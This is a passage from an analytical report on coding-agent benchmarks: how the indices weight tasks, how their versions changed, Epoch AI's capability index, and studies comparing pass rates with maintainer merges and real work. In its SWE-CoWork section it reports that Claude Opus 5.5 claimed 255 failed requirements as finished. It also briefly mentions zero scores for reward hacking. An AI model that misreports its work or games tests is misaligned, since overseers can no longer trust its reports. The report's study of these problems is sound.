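| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Answering questions about how a project's code works | 0.27 |

Each benchmark supplies a third of the index's 100 points, so a Terminal-Bench task is worth 33.3/66 = 0.51 points and a FrontierCode task is worth 33.3/132 = 0.25. A Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as a FrontierCode task only because Terminal-Bench has half as many tasks. By the formula for equal-weight averages, the choice of tasks gives the index a standard error of at most 2.9 points. At that maximum, the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks account for about half of the variance.

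The three benchmarks also give credit differently. Terminal-Bench is pass or fail. A SWE-Atlas answer must meet every item on a list of about ten criteria, and a judge model decides whether it does. FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. An attempt that fails any essential check gets zero, and one that passes them all gets between 70% and 100%, depending on lesser checks. An index score of 60 therefore combines two pass rates and a quality mark, and doesn't mean the agent completed 60% of the tasks.

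FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition claims 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks and says that maintainers chose the tasks by hand. These claims could well be true, but outsiders can't easily check them because the tasks are unreleased. Artificial Analysis also tests Devin, so Cognition has a stake in the results.

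### Errors, timeouts and refusals as zeros

An attempt scores zero if it ends in an error, runs past the time limit or stops because of a safety refusal. Refusals matter here because some tasks involve finding and exploiting security holes. Artificial Analysis handles them in three ways:

- If the provider's safety system blocks the attempt, Artificial Analysis runs it again, up to ten times. The score is zero only if every rerun is blocked.
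- If the model itself declines and the attempt ends there, the score is zero with no second try.
- If the agent switches to another model, which then finishes the job, the result counts like any other.

Under the last rule, a score can include another model's work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in the company's broader Intelligence Index to Claude Opus 4.8. Other evaluators of Fable 5 had to choose between a "pure" score, without Opus 4.8's influence, and a "practical" one that included refusals and handovers.

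Artificial Analysis publishes the share of blocked attempts beside the score, weighting each benchmark equally. If refusals block an agent on 6 of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks every time and on no other tasks, its blocked rate is 3%. Refusals lower its score by at most 3 points, and by less if the agent would have failed some of those tasks anyway. Scoring blocked tasks as zero is right for a customer who does security work, since the tool didn't do the job, but it makes the agent look worse than it is for someone who builds online shops.

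### Eight versions in seven months

| Version | From | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2026 | First release, with a hard subset of SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 1.1 | June | DeepSWE replaces the Pro subset |
| 1.2 | July | SWE-Atlas answers must meet every criterion |
| 1.3 | July | Small adjustment to the same rule |
| 1.4 | August | Terminal-Bench 2.1, with all 89 tasks; zeros for reward hacking |
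| 1.5 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 66 harder tasks; DeepSWE 1.1; SWE-Atlas grading follows Scale AI's published method |
| 2.0 | October | FrontierCode 1.1, with 100 tasks, replaces DeepSWE; new judge and reworded criteria for SWE-Atlas |
| 2.1 | November | FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks; Terminal-Bench 4.1 |

SWE-Atlas is the only one of the three original benchmarks that Artificial Analysis hasn't replaced with different tasks, but its grading has changed four times. The July change could have had a very large effect. If the old score was the share of criteria met, an agent that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would have scored 95%. The new score counts only tasks where the agent meets every criterion. With an average of 10.5 criteria per task, the same agent would score about 58%, and the index would fall by 12 points even though the agent's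 answers hadn't changed.

Index scores are therefore comparable only within one version. Whether a single component's scores are comparable across versions depends on what changed. Terminal-Bench 4.1 corrected the graders but kept the tasks, instructions and working environments of 4.0, so Artificial Analysis could regrade the saved attempts. Regraded scores are comparable with new ones, but 4.0 scores copied from an October table are not. FrontierCode scores from October and November aren't comparable because they cover different numbers of tasks. DeepSWE scores aren't comparable with FrontierCode scores either, though both benchmarks involve changing code in repositories.

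Small updates to an index can also change its scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index at its launch, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. On August 6, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the index with newer grader models and a corrected version of one benchmark, after which Opus 5 scored 63. The company says scores rose slightly because of better grading, while the order of the models stayed largely the same. A comparison of Opus 5's new score with another model's old one would have been off by about two points.

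### Terminal-Bench's version numbers

The Terminal-Bench team now makes such changes regularly. For version 4.0, it removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others. Two of the eight were saturated, which by the team's definition means that every size of model in every family of the latest generation solves the task in five runs out of five. Models refused two more, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility.

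Removing eight tasks can shift a score by several points. If the team added no tasks, the previous version had 74. A model that solved 37 of them (50%), including the two saturated ones, would now score 53% (35 of 66) if it had failed the other six removed tasks, or 44% (29 of 66) if it had solved all eight. The 19 fixes could change the score further, probably upwards in most cases, since impossible tasks become possible.

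Over several versions, removing tasks that every model solves and adding harder ones holds scores down even as models improve. A chart joining the best score on each version would therefore understate progress. Readers can tell from the version number when this is a risk. The first part goes up for changes that require a rerun, including added or removed tasks. The second goes up when regrading is enough, and the third goes up for changes that leave old scores valid, such as documentation edits.

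The team argues that benchmarks are complex programs with bugs, and that maintaining one is better than starting over every year. This seems clearly right for comparing current models. But tracking long-term trends requires linking the versions, which is possible only if at least some models have results on the versions before and after each change.

### How Epoch AI joins 59 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this kind of linking on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. A model doesn't need to have taken every test. Older models took easy reading and arithmetic tests that nobody runs any more, and newer ones take tests on which older models would score zero.

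The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and since revised, applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. These replace ability, task difficulty and discrimination in the formula given earlier, so the formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark instead of its chance of solving a task.

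A small invented example shows how this connects models that share no benchmark. Both benchmarks here have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not tested | 130 |
| Q | 88% | 50% | 150 |
| R | not tested | 73% | 160 |

Model Q took both tests. By the formula, its 88% on the old benchmark puts it 20 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 50% on the new one puts it level with that benchmark's difficulty. The new benchmark is therefore 20 points harder. P is level with the old benchmark and R is 10 points above the new one, so R is 30 points above P. This comparison depends entirely on Q's scores. If Q had memorised the old benchmark, the estimated gap between P and R would be too large. In the real index, many models link the benchmarks, so the results depend much less on any one of them.

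Epoch AI uses each model's best score on a benchmark across effort settings and providers. It also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of the scale provide little information about capability. If a benchmark has a known error rate, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that the highest possible one counts as 100%. It did this for an old version of the mathematics test FrontierMath, which had an error rate of around 40%. This correction would fail for SWE-bench Verified, because Claude Fable 5 has scored well above the limit that OpenAI's count of faulty tasks would imply.

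### ECI values and their intervals

The scale of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. The same gap on the index can correspond to different gains on different benchmarks. Going from 145 to 150 raises the expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 48% to 72% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI.

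Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Hong (2026) then reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. An Epoch AI table from mid-2026 listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.6. A later page, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, gives the best score of any model as 173 and Claude Opus 4.5's as 152, a revision larger than a one-point lead between models.

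Each value comes with a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the model's capability if the statistical model is right. OpenAI's o3 shows how much this range depends on the method:

| Table | o3's value | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 table | 147.1 | 144.4 to 153.0 | 8.6 |
| Epoch AI's later trend table | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | 3.2 |

The value for o3 is the same in both tables, but its interval is less than half as wide in the newer one. The older table also gave GPT-5 an interval, from 147.3 to 156.3. Under the current method, GPT-5 and the other reference model have no uncertainty by definition, and the intervals for other models describe only their distance from these two. This probably explains much of the narrowing, since o3 is close to GPT-5.

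Even a narrow interval covers only part of the uncertainty about a model. It depends on the assumption that a single capability underlies all the scores, and it doesn't account for developers training models specifically for popular benchmarks. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. If so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models.

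### Where the four benchmarks are now

Of SWE-bench, Toolathlon, DS-1000 and SciCode, only SWE-bench is still in any of these indices. The ECI includes SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI runs itself. The Coding Agent Index has had no SWE-bench tasks since June.

None of the four benchmarks is in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which in version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the index. SciCode was included until October, with a weight of 10% in September. Based on the scores Hu and colleagues measured before and after fixing its faulty tasks, a corrected SciCode would have added 4.0 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's total and 3.0 to Claude Fable 5's, changing the gap between these two leading models by about a point.

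Keeping Verified in the ECI makes sense even though the leading models have nearly saturated it. It barely helps distinguish two models that both score 95%, but it lets Epoch AI compare them with the many older models tested on it. Artificial Analysis wants to compare the models people can buy now, so it has good reason to drop benchmarks that Epoch AI keeps in the ECI, such as DeepSWE.

### The case for one figure

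The strongest evidence for using a single score is that benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. (A later paragraph on the same page swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.) If a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too, one score can summarize much of both abilities.

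A single scale also shows trends that no individual benchmark could, because each benchmark in the ECI covers only the range between where models stop scoring zero and where they all score near 100%. On the joined scale, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI's first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be a doubling about every four months. But METR's results are among the index's 59 inputs, so the two measures aren't independent.

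Buyers choosing among dozens of models won't read nine tables of results. They will form an overall impression anyway, perhaps from whichever benchmark the developer put at the top of its announcement. A published average with fixed weights is a better basis for that impression. It also limits the damage from a single faulty benchmark, as SciCode's one-point effect shows.

### What one figure leaves out

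Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that METR's results range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5, and that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. The correlations could be much lower among models released within a few months of each other, which are the ones a buyer chooses between. The 0.73 correlation therefore supports the long-term trend well, but supports using the index to pick between two current models only weakly.

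Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after accounting for a common factor. This factor is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. It gives positive weight to all of the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and accounts for about half of the variation. Most of the rest looks like noise, because random data of the same shape would produce components just as large.

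One further component, which is borderline, is high for models that do well at operating software over many steps but badly at tests with images or video and at the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models. The five lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores from similar models, which may make benchmarks look more alike than they are, so the common factor probably explains less than half of the variation in scores.

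The same post gives two possible reasons for the common factor. One underlying ability may improve everything at once, or developers may be working on many separate abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same either way. But for a job that no developer has trained for, a high index score predicts good performance only if the first explanation is right. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

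Epoch AI also calculates separate values for software engineering and mathematics. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the full index and estimates each model's capability again from the benchmarks in one field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these results, from before the November values:

| Model | General ECI | Software ECI |
|---|---|---|
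| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

The general index puts Astra two points ahead, and the software version puts Fable 5.1 three points ahead. Both gaps are small, but Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern for most generations of Claude, so it probably isn't luck. (These values can't show whether coding has improved faster than mathematics. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace.)

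The Intelligence Index also hides differences of this kind. Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4, with a total of 26.0, scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The total is a poor guide to the model's coding, which scored 7.1 points lower, and a worse guide to its knowledge work, which scored 14.6 points higher.

Changing an index's weights to suit the user helps, but people disagree about which weights are right. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law and finance, with weights based on how often each kind of task comes up there. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reject this weighting for tracking the best models. They think an index should cover the fields where expensive models will make the most difference, and chose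 eleven, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on their index, yet they call it bad at software engineering. A team that wants a coding agent would do better to start from the coding results, which these publishers already show separately.

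## Benchmark scores against engineers' judgement and real work

A patch can pass a benchmark's tests and still be one that a project or employer would reject. Researchers have checked how often this happens by showing passing patches to maintainers, and by giving agents larger jobs, private company code and paid freelance projects. Agents mostly do much worse on these checks than on SWE-bench Verified, although their results on freelance projects improved very quickly in 2026.

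### What maintainers would merge

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed AI patches for 95 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The 296 patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

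Reviewers don't always agree, so METR mixed in 47 gold patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 points below the pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Those two gaps imply roughly these averages for the five models:

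| Measure | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | 58% |
| Maintainers would merge it | 23% |
| Merge rate divided by 0.68 | 33% |

The maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. They rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because they broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the issue, which fits the earlier finding that added tests expose wrong patches. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

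METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

These figures are unstable because Verified tasks don't vary much in length, and METR trusts only the large difference in level. But GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last, so a different grader may change the models' ranking as well as lower their scores.

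METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code. The models got one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The set-up was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. But METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

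The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so nobody can tell whether the patches were worse or the reviewer was stricter.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the agent's earlier work. Telling an agent "that's wrong" after a failed request and letting it try one repair raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. A maintainer would explain what was wrong, which might help more.

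### Most tests passed, few assignments finished

The human patches in METR's sample change about 17 lines on average. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests eleven models on 101 much larger development assignments in 101 real repositories. The agent works in a simulated company with 26 colleagues and has to find out from them and from company records what to build. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), it starts with about 200 words of instructions and has eight hours. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines in 60 files on average.

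| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes. As with SciCode's multi-step problems, this rule alone could produce a gap of this size. If an assignment had six independent parts and an agent got each one right 63% of the time, it would complete 0.63⁶, or about 6%, of its assignments.

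But independent mistakes can't be the full explanation. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, it passed almost 79% of the tests. By the same arithmetic, it should then have completed 24% of the assignments, but it completed only 8 assignments. Nearly every assignment seems to contain something that the agent gets wrong even when it has the instructions.

Some of those failures could be the benchmark's fault. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a single broken test can make an assignment impossible to pass, and the risk grows with the number of tests. If 1% of tests were faulty and each assignment had 50 tests, about 40% of the assignments would be impossible. An audit like OpenAI's would show whether SWE-CoWork has this problem.

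The logs do show plenty of real mistakes, though. Opus 5.5 usually asked the right colleague, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up in 153 of 450 cases. It also reported 826 requirements as finished, and 255 of them failed their tests. For an employer, this last problem may be worse than unfinished work, because somebody has to discover which reports are false. (The colleagues were themselves a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Real ones might have chased the agent up.)

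The payments company Stripe found a similar gap in its tests of payment integrations. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that the average score was 78.1% but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

Strict grading doesn't always produce low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates nine-hour workdays in a company and counts a day as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the 56 workdays, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. These results don't conflict with those from SWE-CoWork, because *ORGWorld* tests general office work rather than programming, and Fable 5.2 is newer than the two SWE-CoWork leaders.

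Which way of counting is right depends on the user. A customer can't do much with a billing system that passes 63% of its tests, but an engineer who would otherwise write all 3,000 lines may be glad to have most of them written.

### Private company code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code that the company licensed from other businesses, so models can't find the solutions online. In one task, invoices are going out without tax. The agent has to apply a different tax rule for each business, leave exempt customers untaxed and file each settled invoice with the tax authority. The instructions describe the business problem, and the agent has to find the relevant code itself.

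Specific Labs ran eight models, each in a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, eight times on each of ten tasks, for 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%. Kimi K3 scored 18.8%, although it had solved 88% of the HARD subset of SWE-Bench Pro V2.

Ten tasks are far too few for a precise score. By the formula for repeated runs, the standard error of Fable's 38.8% is about 5 points if all ten tasks are equally hard for it, and about 15 points if it always solves some and never solves the others. Fable's lead over Astra, 31 successes to 27, is smaller than the eight runs that each task contributes.

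The low scores also don't show that private code makes the tasks hard, since vaguer instructions, bigger changes or faulty tests could have the same effect. Specific Labs has an interest in the private-code explanation because private code sets its benchmark apart. Outsiders can't see the code, so they can't check the tests against it.

### Paid freelance projects

Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to measure whether agents can do work that people pay for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects representing over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the agent attempts each whole project, and human evaluators then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects where they rate the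 agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

| Date | Best score | System |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Best agent at launch |
| First half of 2026 | 4.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The two middle scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last from Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best result rose from 6 to about 99 of 240 projects in 13 months. The latest score has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain the rise. Some of it may come from the stronger scaffolding that the Center for AI Safety gave the newer models in mid-2026.

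The index is less informative about programming in particular, because software development is only one of its 23 fields, which also include architecture and video animation. An agent could raise its score a lot by learning to produce better drawings, without getting better at programming.

### Broad labels, one pass rate

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Berndt and colleagues found that seven of eight coding benchmarks report a pass rate. They also labelled the ability each benchmark is meant to measure, and some of these labels are as broad as "software engineering capability".

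Only two of the eight benchmarks, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, explicitly state which ability they measure. The researchers inferred labels for the other six, and one person did the reading with help from a language model. Some of the mismatch between broad labels and narrow measures may therefore come from the researchers' choice of labels. The missing statements are still a problem, because readers can't judge whether tasks cover an unstated ability.

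They also checked what the seven benchmarks with enough public data record about each task. Six list the repository and four list the programming language, but only two record difficulty. Terminal-Bench includes an estimate of how long an expert would need, and SWE-Bench Pro labels some tasks as hard. Without difficulty data, a reader can't tell whether a system that scores 70% fails at random or fails nearly every task that takes longer than an hour.

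Berndt and colleagues ask that claims about broad ability be backed by evidence that scores are stable and predict related outcomes. They don't call any of the benchmarks invalid, and they did not audit how the makers had validated them.

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, go further. They make three complaints, each with a remedy:

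- **A score mixes the model with its harness.** Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 58.0% to 79.8% on one Terminal-Bench leaderboard, depending on the harness. They want every submission to specify the set-up and include at least one comparison that changes something other than the model.
- **The tests come from one reference solution.** They want tests that accept any design with the right behaviour.
- **A failed task doesn't show which part of the system failed.** They want evaluators to test parts such as the instructions and the automatic checks separately.

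The audits of SWE-bench support the second complaint well. The third matters more to people who build agents than to people who choose between them. The researchers all work at Tessl, a company with its own evaluation methods for coding agents, but they answer the main objections fairly. For example, they agree that whole-system scores reflect real use, and object only to using them alone.

They also cite a study of 456,000 pull requests by coding agents, in which projects accepted between 35% and 64%, and contrast this with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is weak because people choose which jobs to give an agent, and a project can reject a good patch because it doesn't want the feature.

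### Graders that ask about merging

Several newer benchmarks are designed to measure whether a maintainer would accept the work. For FrontierCode, Cognition had more than 20 maintainers write tasks for their own projects and define what "mergeable" means there. They spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* shows only the weighted quality score, averaged over five runs, not Cognition's separate pass rate.

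Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) replaces long specifications with short messages like those an engineer might send a colleague. Its example message has 639 characters, compared with 6,008 for the Google Books task in SWE-Bench Pro. Because an agent can't guess function names from such a short message, a second agent writes tests that adapt to each submitted solution. To count as "tasteful", a solution must pass both these tests and the fixed ones, and meet thresholds for bloat, project practice and taste.

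*SWE Atlas* includes 90 test-writing tasks and 70 tasks on restructuring code, and it grades maintainability as well as behaviour. In *sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether agents can act like very senior engineers, working code can fail because the agent overstated what it had done or didn't mention a risk. The strongest agent passes about half its attempts.

Do such graders predict useful work better than tests do? Three models have both kinds of result on Senior SWE-Bench, from Ehrenberg's figures, and a score on the Remote Labor Index:

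| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 6.3% |

Ranking the three models by tasteful solves, but not by basic solves, gives the same order as ranking them on freelance projects. This is encouraging but very weak evidence, because two random orders of three models match one time in six.

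### The case for ordinary tests

Tests are easy to run and repeat. A developer can rerun the same 500 checks after each change to an agent, but can't ask four maintainers to review every version. Writing 150 FrontierCode tasks at 40 hours each would take 6,000 hours.

Human judgement is also inconsistent, as METR's results on gold patches showed, and a model used as a judge has its own biases. Tests apply the same standard to every solution. A test can still enforce one programmer's choice, such as naming a function `get_annotation`, but anyone can read the test and object.

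The best argument for coding benchmarks is that models' scores have risen along with their performance on paid work. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best models improved greatly on coding benchmarks and rose from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. These improvements are probably related.

Still, any two measures that rise over the same period will be correlated. Benchmark scores and performance on real work have also improved at very different rates. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 95.0% on Verified by June 2026, so scores there could hardly rise to reflect the later jump from 15.8% to 41.3% on freelance projects. High scores haven't always meant useful help, either. In early 2025, when the best models solved 40% to 52% of Verified, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. Today's agents are far better, so that result is probably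 weak evidence about them, but nobody could have predicted it from the scores.

### What would show that a score predicts usefulness

A convincing study would compare benchmark scores with results on real jobs:

1. The researchers choose the outcome in advance, such as the share of patches that a team merges, the engineers' hours saved, or the share of changes that the team later has to undo.
2. They test systems released within a few months of each other, to take out the shared upward trend.
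3. They assign incoming jobs to the systems at random, so that no system gets the easy ones, and hide from reviewers which system did the work.
4. They check whether the benchmark predicts the outcome better than something simpler, such as the release date or a combined index.

The study would also need many systems. With ten, an observed correlation of 0.7 between score and outcome would have a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.92, so there might be almost no relationship. With thirty, the interval would be about 0.45 to 0.85. Thirty comparable agents rarely come out within a few months, so the evidence would have to accumulate over several rounds.

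A cheaper step would be to have maintainers review 100 randomly chosen passing patches from each leading system and to publish the merge rate beside the score. If they accepted 40%, the standard error would be about 5 points. A sample of that size couldn't reliably rank systems with similar merge rates, but it could show whether the gap METR found in older models has closed.
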